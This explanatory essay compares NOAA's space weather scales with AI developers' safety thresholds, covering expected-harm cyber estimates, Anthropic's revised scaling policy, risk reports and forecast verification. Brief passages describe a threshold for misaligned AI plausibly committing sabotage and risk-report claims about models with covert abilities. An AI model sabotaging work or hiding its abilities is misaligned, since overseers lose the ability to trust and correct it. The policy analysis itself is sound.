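Participants in the STPI review wanted NOAA to adopt parts of this approach. Some suggested replacing the list of possible effects beside each grade with a statement that suggests an action, such as "Energy networks may need active management or monitoring." Pechkis and colleagues support the idea with research on risk communication, which finds that people are more likely to prepare when they believe preparing will work. The statements would have to differ by sector, since a grid operator and an airline need different information about the same storm.

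The Met Office already issues something like this for space weather. One of its charts uses four colours to show how badly storms are likely to disrupt radio and satellite navigation over Britain in the next two days, with a separate entry for each frequency band. Forecasters can change the rules behind the colours as they learn more about how storms affect equipment, without users having to change their procedures. The airlines that wrote S4 into their manuals would have benefited from this. The drawback, again, is that entries from different years are hard to compare.

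### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

In AI, the argument starts from the observation that a capability does no harm until someone uses it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. One such threshold might be that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries have long used such limits. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

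How dangerous a capability is depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues say that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is. This can make a threshold too strict. Without a common unit, a company may also tolerate much more risk from one capability than from another without noticing. Estimating both risks in expected deaths or dollars would let the company compare them. And if it sets the acceptable level of risk before testing, it will find it harder to accept whatever risk the tests reveal.

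Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advise against basing decisions about whether to release a model directly on risk estimates, because the estimates are still too unreliable. They recommend that a company first state how much risk it would accept, then model the routes from capability to harm to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the company's capability threshold, which it mainly relies on to make decisions. Risk estimates help set the threshold, but the company responds when a test shows that a model has reached it, and testing a model is much easier than estimating its risk.

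Grading expected harm requires deciding how much risk to accept, which is harder than it sounds. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Choosing a baseline is also hard. Criminals attacked computers long before AI, so a threshold for cyber risk should count only the harm that AI adds. It should count this in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. A company could measure the added harm against a world without AI or against one that already has its competitors' models, but with the second baseline, each reckless release would make the next company's model look safer.

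### "Additional expected harm at severe scale"

Google DeepMind's thresholds use expected harm more directly than those of the other large developers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the September 2025 version of its safety framework, in which a model reached the cyber threshold if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used the same phrase about help for people with low to medium resources, and Google DeepMind (2025) used it again for a new threshold on models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour. OpenAI's High grade for cybersecurity, by contrast, describes what the model can do. A model that few attackers were in a position to use could therefore be High at OpenAI and below the threshold at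 Google DeepMind.

None of these definitions specifies how much harm counts as "severe". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, adds a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels for significant rather than severe risks. It also lists factors the company considers when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, including how well its safeguards work, how widely it will offer the model, how often similar harm has happened before, and what other public models can do. The company reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, which is the baseline problem in practice. The company also concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The thresholds refer to expected harm, but the framework gives no figure that an outsider could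 check.

### Attempts, success and harm per success

Anterola and colleagues try to supply the figures. They want a common minimum for all companies, measured the same way, and they give a recent example of why one is needed. Testers have been running AI models through a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI graded it High, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. Anthropic, by contrast, had no cyber threshold in its framework when it published results that month for Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts in the later of two evaluations.

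For each type of attack, the paper defines expected harm as follows:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The next step is to calculate this with and without AI, subtract the second figure from the first, and add up the differences across all types of attack. The total assumes a public API, through which anyone can send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A multiplier then adjusts the total for other kinds of release. The multiplier is 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify. For a public service with filters, it is between 0.45 and 0.60, depending on the attacker. For a service restricted to vetted customers, it ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who would rarely pass the vetting, to 0.09 for state-backed attackers, who can pose as legitimate businesses.

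The baseline is an estimated $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage without AI, with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide this among ten types of attack, from mass phishing to the compromise of a whole country's systems. They choose the number of attempts, success rate and cost for each type so that the damage from all ten adds up to the total.

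Ransomware and network takeovers at large companies are one of the ten. Without AI, the paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. A publicly available model with the ability of Mythos Preview increases the number of attempts by 10 per cent, and these extra attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, causing 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion, in harm. The original 50,000 attempts cause the same harm with or without AI, so AI adds $12 billion a year.

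The answer depends heavily on what goes in:

| Change to the ransomware example | Harm added per year |
|---|---|
| None | $12 billion |
| Success rate of 0.30, from an earlier evaluation of the same model | $6 billion |
| Success rate of 0.084, from multiplying the phases of an attack | $1.7 billion |
| Worldwide baseline of $100 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Worldwide baseline of $1 trillion | $24 billion |
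| Existing attackers also use the model and succeed 60 per cent of the time | $32 billion |
| Open weights | $24 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.1 billion |

All of these inputs are in the paper except the assumption about existing attackers. The paper applies the 60 per cent success rate only to the extra attempts. Existing attackers would presumably use the model too, and if their success rate rose from 50 to 60 per cent, the added harm would nearly triple.

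The success rates of 0.60 and 0.084 are the most awkward pair because both are meant to describe the same thing. The higher one is the share of simulated attacks that Mythos Preview completed. The lower one is the product of the chances of getting through each phase, such as breaking in (0.60), running malicious code (0.50), gaining wider permissions (0.70) and spreading to other machines (0.65). Anterola and colleagues use the higher figure in their totals and describe the sevenfold gap as an open question. Neither figure is very good evidence about real attacks on large companies, because the simulation always starts from the same way in and the phase estimates come from a study of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The lower figure also fits badly with the rest of the example, since it would make an attack with AI's help about one-sixth as likely to succeed as one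 without it.

### What the cyber total can and cannot decide

Across all ten types of attack, the model adds $67.9 billion of harm a year through a public API. Anterola and colleagues compare this with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from the definitions of catastrophic risk in California and New York law. The result they consider firmest is that public access far exceeds this level. The added harm is still $13.6 billion even if worldwide cybercrime costs only $100 billion. If only vetted customers have access, the total falls to $0.32 billion, but that figure depends on multipliers for which they cite no evidence. They present the multipliers as targets for an audit, and calculate that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to bring the added harm down to $1 billion.

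A more serious weakness for a threshold is that about 73 per cent of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other low-skill crime, and the simulated network attack does not measure how much a model helps with these. On the calculation's assumptions, a model that failed every attempt at the simulation would still add $49.9 billion, so a limit of $1 billion would not separate Mythos Preview from much weaker models. The calculation also leaves out defence. AI can filter phishing emails, and if it prevented three-quarters of the added low-skill crime, the total would drop to $30.7 billion.

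Perhaps because of this, the minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyber risk does not depend on the dollar figures. A model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete the simulated attack from beginning to end with a fixed amount of computing. They say this capability threshold would stand even if the harm estimates changed. To avoid a decision based on a single lucky attempt, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they specify, known as Clopper–Pearson, the lower end is above zero as soon as one attempt succeeds, so a single lucky attempt still meets the requirement. Requiring two or three completions would do what they want.

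### Five times the trend in AI research

Anterola and colleagues grade AI that automates AI research by how much it speeds up progress rather than by expected harm, because faster progress could make many other risks worse and nobody can list the pathways or count the attempts. Their proposed minimum is a model that speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months.

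The figure of five comes from OpenAI's Critical grade, which describes a generation's progress in one-fifth of the usual time. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, measured over a year. The paper shows that the two are equivalent in how much extra progress they produce. A year at double speed produces two years' worth of progress, and three months at five times the speed produces fifteen months' worth, so each adds one year. Google DeepMind's threshold mentions only progress "substantially accelerating", so it is compatible with either.

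The paper measures speed with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 about four and a half months later, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's models had earlier been improving by 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as the trend, well short of five times.

This method is attractively simple, since anyone with the scores can repeat the calculation. But it only detects acceleration after the fact, because a new model's effect on the speed of research shows up in the scores of its successors, when the company has already been using it for months. Anthropic's own threshold also covers acceleration the company only expects. Crossing the proposed minimum also does not show that AI caused the acceleration. A company that bought far more chips might cross it too, although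 Anterola and colleagues argue that such rapid progress would deserve extra precautions whatever the cause.

### Too little data on harm

The main objection to grading expected harm is that there isn't enough evidence to do it. Space weather experts told STPI this about solar storms, even though storms have been disturbing power grids and radio for generations. AI has a much shorter record. Koessler and colleagues note that estimates of AI risk have to rely mostly on modeling and expert opinion. They add that the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

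Expected harm is hardest to grade for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning and obtaining materials to delivery and avoiding detection. An attacker has to get through all of them, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Some stages have more than one route, which makes them easier to pass than a single estimate would suggest. But the paper doesn't estimate the number of attempts, the overall chance of success or the number of casualties. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there is no data from which to calculate these figures.

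Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. General-purpose models help most with knowledge and planning, while the main obstacles are still physical materials and practical laboratory skill. Anthropic ran trials in which people wrote protocols with and without a model's help. Scores improved by a factor of 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise.

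The paper can only describe what a threshold for biology would look like, and no one has yet collected the expert estimates it would need. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulations to account for their uncertainty. The threshold might apply if the model at least doubled the chance of success at the 90th percentile of these simulations, and the improvement came at the stages that hold attackers back. The second condition matters because better planning advice alone could double the chance of success but leave it minute.

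### What an auditor could check

Supporters of grading expected harm can reply that leaving the assumptions unstated does not remove them. A company that sets its threshold at "meaningful" help for novices has either guessed how many novices would try, how far they would get and how much damage they would do, or chosen the threshold without considering these questions. When it releases a model, it accepts some level of risk, whether or not it has written that level down.

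Because the ransomware example states its inputs, a reader can see that the answer depends on 0.60 rather than 0.084, that the multiplier for vetted customers has no source, and that the calculation leaves out existing attackers. Anterola and colleagues list the uncertain inputs, the evidence that would settle each one, and who might supply it. Insurers could provide ransomware claims. Auditors could try to pass a company's customer checks with false documents and count how often they succeed. If they got through one time in ten, the multiplier of 0.001 for low-skilled criminals would be hard to defend.

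This is a good reply for cyber risk, where attacks happen every day and someone usually knows what they cost, but it is much weaker for biological risk. An auditor of biological risk estimates can check whether experts gave them independently and whether the arithmetic is right, but can't compare them with any attacks. A published figure may look more reliable than it is, especially once people quote it without its assumptions. For biological risk, the most useful result of the exercise is a list of the stages at which AI would have to help before the danger rose substantially, and testers can use that list without a total.

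## The case for fewer grades or written risk assessments

The cyber total of $67.9 billion is given to three significant figures, although one disputed input can change its ransomware part sevenfold. Warning scales can be too precise in the same way. If forecasters can't reliably tell a coming G3 storm from a coming G4 storm, a watch that names one of them implies knowledge they don't have. One remedy is to use fewer grades. Another is to rely less on grades and publish a written account of what the assessors know, what they doubt and why they made their decision.

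### Five grades for observing, three for forecasting

Pechkis and colleagues heard the argument for fewer grades mainly from forecasters and space weather scientists. The G-scale is the only one of NOAA's scales on which forecasters predict a specific grade, and they do so from solar wind data, visual inspection of the Sun and experience. They were generally more comfortable with three grades (minor, moderate and strong). Some suggested using only two, storm or no storm, which is roughly how forecasters already predict radiation storms. One interviewee said the scales imply "a certain level of precision and certainty that we just don't have".

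This complaint applies only to predictions. Once a storm has arrived, magnetometers can distinguish Kp 7 from Kp 8, and according to the review, observers could use even more than five grades. NOAA could therefore grade its alerts finely and its watches coarsely, provided the boundaries of the two scales lined up. It already does a little of this, since its top watch category is "G4 or greater" and its top warning category is "G3 or greater". But precision can't be the only reason for that grouping, because warnings have fewer grades than watches even though they are issued later, with better data.

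Suppose forecasters usually come within one grade of the storm that arrives. A G3 watch then covers anything from G2 to G4. A grid operator that alerts its staff at G4 learns only that it might have to, which it could also learn from a warning of a possible strong storm. But merging grades does not improve the forecasts. Forecasters have fewer boundaries to get wrong, but a storm near the line between moderate and strong can still fall on either side, and each mistake is bigger. Merging also hides some of what forecasters know. If everything from G3 up counts as strong, a forecaster who sees signs of a G5 storm can't show that in the grade.

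Survey respondents were evenly split on whether fewer grades would make the scales more useful, but there were only 25 responses, so each side had about a dozen people at most. Some participants wanted to keep five grades to match the hurricane and tornado scales. Pechkis and colleagues found little research to support five over any other number, and noted that earthquake and tsunami severity scales have 12. People in aviation asked for red, amber and green because their other information already uses colours, not because they doubted the forecasts.

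Most of the survey respondents wanted information about uncertainty instead. A watch might give a 60 per cent chance of G3 or above and a 15 per cent chance of G4 or above. The review cites studies in which people who had such information understood forecasts better, and others suggesting that it can improve decisions if forecasters present it well. For airlines and grid operators with their own procedures, this is probably better than merging grades, because each can decide how likely a G4 storm must be before it acts. But forecasters would have to give reliable probabilities, which is harder than choosing between minor, moderate and strong.

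### Why two AI developers cut back their levels

The grades that AI developers assign are more like watches than alerts, so the forecasters' argument should apply more strongly to them.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four grades: low, medium, high and critical. The company removed the lower two in April 2025 because it had not been using them. Under the first version, it could release a model only if the model scored medium or below with safeguards in place, so release depended on the boundary between medium and high. Removing a grade that leads to no action matters little to the company but more to outsiders, who could previously have seen a model rise from low to medium before it reached high. Google DeepMind did the opposite in April 2026, when it added its lower tier of "tracked" capability levels.

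Anthropic cut back its use of levels for a different reason. Its first framework applied the AI Safety Levels to models as well as to safeguards, so a whole model could be ASL-2 or ASL-3. In October 2024 the company restricted the levels to safeguards and tied these to separate capability thresholds. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in March 2025 the company also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it reached the level below, on the grounds that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may be close to the line in biology and far from it in automating research, and a single number can't represent both. NOAA avoids this problem by using three separate scales, although a few participants in the STPI review wanted to merge them.

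### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic was having trouble even with single thresholds by February 2026. On February 10 it acknowledged that ruling out its AI R&D-4 threshold was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its framework, a complete rewrite, and said that its pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

Anthropic gives biology as an example. Its models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that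 crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but a company can't make a strong case for action when it is unsure whether its model has crossed the threshold.

Merging grades helps forecasters who can't tell G3 from G4, because they can usually still tell a storm from a quiet day. It would not have helped Anthropic, which could not say which side of a single threshold its model was on, since a scale can't have fewer than one threshold. Anthropic therefore shifted its emphasis from levels to written assessments.

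### Risk reports and a roadmap

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (2026) dropped that wording. It kept a table of capability thresholds but listed two responses for each, one that Anthropic plans to carry out itself and one that it thinks the whole industry should adopt. At the threshold for new kinds of biological weapon, for example, the company promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter and would probably include security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

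The framework also introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals for the company's safety work, which the company calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers the company's released models and any riskier ones it uses internally. For each model, the report must describe how the model might cause a catastrophe, the evidence on its abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether the company believes the model has crossed a threshold and, if the company thinks the benefits justify the risk, explain why.

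The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, give an idea of what a written assessment looks like. The section on misaligned models makes eight numbered claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". The report also lists ways the analysis could be wrong, such as models having stronger covert abilities than the company believes. A single overall grade would leave all of this out. But "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" are also grades, so the report still uses grading, applied to separate claims. This lets a critic object to one claim without rejecting the overall conclusion.

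### Which thresholds remain

Anthropic revised the framework four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What a model would have to do | Changes since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | None |
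| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Version 3.0 referred to significant help for moderately resourced teams; the damage must now be comparable to or worse than COVID-19, where before it had to be far beyond it |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Have enough access and ability that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | New name; previously "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" |
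| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or contribute to a doubling of the rate of AI progress | Version 3.0 referred to a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |

The last threshold has needed the most rewriting. Readers of version 3.0 could not tell whether it meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so in April version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. In the framework's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, which effectively scales up AI systems by a factor of nine. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 81 (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

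In July, version 3.4 added that the threshold does not apply if AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, because progress would then have no clear reason to accelerate further. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". The company declared in November that it had met the threshold, but in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it had written that this model had not, "though this assessment is uncertain" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

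Version 3.0 also removed several items, including radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Cyber operations had never had a formal threshold and were only listed as a capability under "active assessment". Anthropic does not explain these removals in the framework. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That explanation is harder to accept for cyber operations, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have cyber thresholds, and within weeks Claude Mythos Preview was completing most of its attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network.

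Anthropic also dropped AI R&D-4, the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, which it had said two weeks earlier it could barely rule out. On the forecasters' argument, that difficulty is a good reason to drop it, because a threshold that nobody can place is of little use. But AI R&D-4 was the only research threshold between the abilities of current models and a doubling of AI progress, and crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic itself notes that earlier thresholds, or ones that are easier to measure, might be sensible.

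### Honesty about constraints, or a broken promise

The argument over version 3.0 was mostly about the promise to pause. Anthropic's main defence is that it can't keep the industry safe by pausing on its own. Less careful companies would carry on and set the pace, it argues, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Holden Karnofsky, who had originally proposed if-then commitments, led the rewrite. He now thinks companies know too little about the future to choose binding commitments wisely. Williams and Freund describe another problem that matters more for designing a warning scale. Under the old framework, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. A severe enough automatic response can therefore distort the grade meant to trigger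 it.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to accept it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used an escape clause, which let it lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. That would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they consider the best of the three. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything like the risk reports.

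The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz made the case against in two posts in April 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's commitments. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move. Mowshowitz concludes that the framework now contains "no commitments, only statements of intent".

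The two sides agree more than they appear to. Mowshowitz thinks that announcing the change openly was much better than quietly breaking the promise later, and he says that almost nobody wants Anthropic to pause purely because it once said it would. Williams and Freund concede that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding. They still disagree about whether those people should have known better. Mowshowitz is more convincing on this, since the words "public commitment" were in the opening sentence of version 2.2 and the escape clause was, according to Williams and Freund, in a footnote. This dispute doesn't settle whether reports work better than levels, because a company can break a promise regardless of how good the promised system was.

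### What happens when nothing is automatic

When a radiation storm reaches S4, an airline dispatcher plans a lower altitude without having to argue for it. A customer, a regulator or another AI company can likewise decide in advance what to do when a model is rated "High". With a document like Anthropic's first Risk Report, which ran to 104 pages, each of them has to read it and judge the argument before deciding what to do, perhaps while the model is already in use.

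Timing makes this worse because new models appear about every two months, more often than the reports, as Mowshowitz points out in a second post under the same title. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model it uses only internally, it has up to 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly more risk than earlier ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior official, must still approve releases, but Mowshowitz objects that models no longer have to pass a gate before release and that the company decides for itself whether its safety argument is strong enough.

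Version 3.4 requires a delay in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead with a model at or near the automated-research threshold and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. Neither covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely case.

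Karnofsky sees the lack of an automatic response as an advantage, arguing that people will write more honestly if their conclusions can't stop a release. He may well be right. NOAA's grades also have no consequences for the forecasters who issue them, but the grades still lead to action because users have written rules based on them. Few outsiders have written such rules for Anthropic's reports.

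Deadlines might replace some of the pressure to prepare that the levels used to create. Anthropic credits the old framework with the increasingly accurate filters it built to meet the ASL-3 standard, and the roadmap is supposed to push the company in a similar way. One of the roadmap's goals was an automated system for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is encouraging, but Anthropic had chosen a goal it expected to reach, whereas the old levels were based on what safety seemed to require, whether or not the company could manage it.

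In November 2026 Anthropic showed that it could hold back without a rule requiring it to. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work, though no security incident had prompted the delay. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

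The delay counts against the view that only a binding promise could make the company slow down. It is much weaker evidence that a written assessment can replace a threshold, because outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the framework and cannot tell what would lead to another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause but says the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That depends on the judgement of the company's leaders, so other people can't plan around it the way an airline plans around S4.

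One measure that Anthropic announced in November does take effect automatically. After training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future models. It calls the wait experimental. The rule requires only a yes-or-no judgment, like a forecast of storm or no storm, and nobody has to establish how dangerous the model is. The wait is a small precaution compared with the pause that the old framework promised. But because it is so mild, the company has little reason to avoid a yes and may actually carry it out every time.

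## Can a warning system's forecasts be checked?

Anyone can mark a forecast of storm or no storm right or wrong once the day is over, which they can't do with a written risk report. After a few thousand days, the marks show whether the forecaster does better than a simple rule would. Meteorologists call this process verification. Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, applied it to 9,828 days of NOAA's flare forecasts and concluded that they were no better than simple rules. Their own figures support a milder conclusion, but the record of forecasts made the calculation possible. AI developers have published very few forecasts that events could prove wrong.

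### Hits, misses and false alarms

A yes-or-no forecast can turn out in four ways:

| | Flare | No flare |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast: flare** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Forecast: no flare** | Miss | Correct negative |

Several scores come from counting the days in each box:

- hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms)
- false positive rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct negatives)
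- true skill statistic = hit rate − false positive rate

The hit rate is the share of flare days that the forecaster predicted. The false alarm ratio is the share of flare forecasts that were wrong, and the false positive rate is the share of flare-free days on which the forecaster predicted a flare. People often confuse the last two, and NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *ROC (Receiver Operating Characteristic) curves* adds to the confusion by calling the false positive rate the "false alarm rate".

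Suppose flares occur on 10 days out of 1,000, and a forecaster predicts flares on 100 days, including all 10. The false alarm ratio is 90 per cent, but the false positive rate is 9 per cent, because it divides the 90 false alarms by the 990 days without a flare. The true skill statistic is 0.91. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and someone who gave the same answer every day would score 0.

Camporeale and Berger warn that when an event is rare, a forecaster can have a high true skill statistic and still raise many false alarms. *JW-Flare* (2025) reports that its AI flare-prediction model caught all 79 X-class cases in the test and had a true skill statistic of 0.95, which implies a false positive rate of about 5 per cent. At the same rates, a forecaster covering NOAA's 9,828 days would catch every X-class flare day but raise about 480 false alarms, so roughly two in three of its flare forecasts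 would be wrong.

Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were right, is the least useful score. X-class flares, which cause radio blackouts of R3 and above, occurred on 254 of the 9,828 days. Someone who forecast "no X-class flare" every day would have been right on 9,574 days, an accuracy of 97.4 per cent, but would have had a hit rate of zero.

NOAA doesn't actually forecast yes or no. It gives a probability, so a checker who wants to fill in the four boxes has to pick a cut-off and count every forecast at or above it as a yes. The Brier score avoids this by using the probabilities themselves:

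Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if a flare occurs and 0 if not. A 30 per cent forecast therefore scores 0.49 on a flare day and 0.09 on a quiet day, and lower is better. To find out whether a score is any good, checkers compare it with the score of some simple baseline:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A positive result means that the forecaster did better than the baseline.

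A reliability diagram shows calibration, which is how closely forecast probabilities match the frequency of flares. To draw one, the checker takes all the days with a 30 per cent forecast, works out how often a flare followed, and does the same for every other probability. If flares followed only 15 per cent of the time, the 30 per cent forecasts were too high. The area under the ROC curve measures how well the forecasts rank the days and does not depend on calibration. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen flare day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen quiet day, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

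### NOAA's forecasters against simple rules

The study began partly with a conversation in which a representative of the Dutch Ministry of Defence told one of its authors that people routinely used NOAA's flare forecasts on the assumption that someone regularly checked them. NOAA's forecasters sort sunspot groups by type, look up how often each type has flared in the past, adjust the figures using their own judgement, and combine them into a flare probability for the whole Sun.

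Camporeale and Berger compared this with several baselines. Persistence predicts that tomorrow will be like today. Climatology uses the past frequency of flares on days with a similar number of sunspots and a similar time since the last flare. Logistic regression and naive Bayes, two standard statistical methods, use the same two inputs. A final baseline averages the others. To avoid giving the statistical baselines the benefit of hindsight, Camporeale and Berger refitted them every month using only earlier data.

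For X-class flares one day ahead, the results were as follows. The false positive rates follow from the other published figures.

| Forecast | Cut-off | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | False positive rate | True skill statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 50% | 8% | 61% | under 1% | 0.08 |
| Average of baselines | 50% | 18% | 81% | 2% | 0.16 |
| Persistence | none needed | 21% | 79% | 2% | 0.19 |
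| NOAA | 5% | 93% | 93% | 32% | 0.61 |
| Average of baselines | 26% | 84% | 95% | 39% | 0.45 |
| Logistic regression | 3% | 69% | 94% | 27% | 0.42 |
| Climatology | 3% | 38% | 91% | 11% | 0.27 |

With a 50 per cent cut-off, NOAA's forecasters caught about 20 of the 254 X-class days and raised about 30 false alarms, which made them very slightly less accurate than never forecasting an X-class flare. Persistence, the method of assuming that tomorrow will be like today, caught more than twice as many X-class days. For the more common M-class flares, NOAA had a hit rate of 53 per cent and a false alarm ratio of 38 per cent, close to the 57 per cent and 43 per cent for persistence.

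The lower half of the table uses the cut-off that gives each method its best true skill statistic. For NOAA, this is 5 per cent. At that cut-off, its forecasters caught nearly every X-class day but also raised false alarms on about 3,000 days, or almost one day in three.

### The verdict depends on the score

Camporeale and Berger conclude that NOAA's forecasts don't outperform the baselines and are badly calibrated. Yet NOAA had the best or joint-best Brier score for both classes of flare, and the best area under the curve. Camporeale and Berger discount the Brier scores because even an uninformative forecast can score well when events are rare. Never forecasting an X-class flare, for example, scores 0.026, where 0 is perfect.

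The scores for X-class flares, rounded to two decimal places, are too coarse to show how much NOAA's forecasters added. NOAA scored 0.02 (lower is better), but so did logistic regression, and forecasting the long-run frequency of 2.6 per cent every day would have scored about 0.025. The evidence is better for M-class flares. NOAA scored 0.11, slightly better than the best baseline's 0.12 and much better than the 0.16 that forecasting the long-run frequency of 20.6 per cent every day would have scored.

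The argument about rare events doesn't apply to the area under the curve. For X-class flares, NOAA scored 0.87 on that measure and the best baseline scored 0.80, so NOAA's forecasters were noticeably better at telling which days were more dangerous. NOAA also had the highest true skill statistic at the best cut-offs for both flare classes and all three lead times, though its margin for M-class flares was only 0.01 or 0.02.

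The 50 per cent cut-off makes NOAA's forecasts look worse than they are. Even on the day after an X-class flare, the chance of another is only about 20 per cent, so a forecaster who gives honest probabilities will hardly ever reach 50. The persistence method forecasts another flare with certainty on those days. It correctly predicts more flares than NOAA does, but its Brier score of 0.04 is worse than the score for never forecasting a flare.

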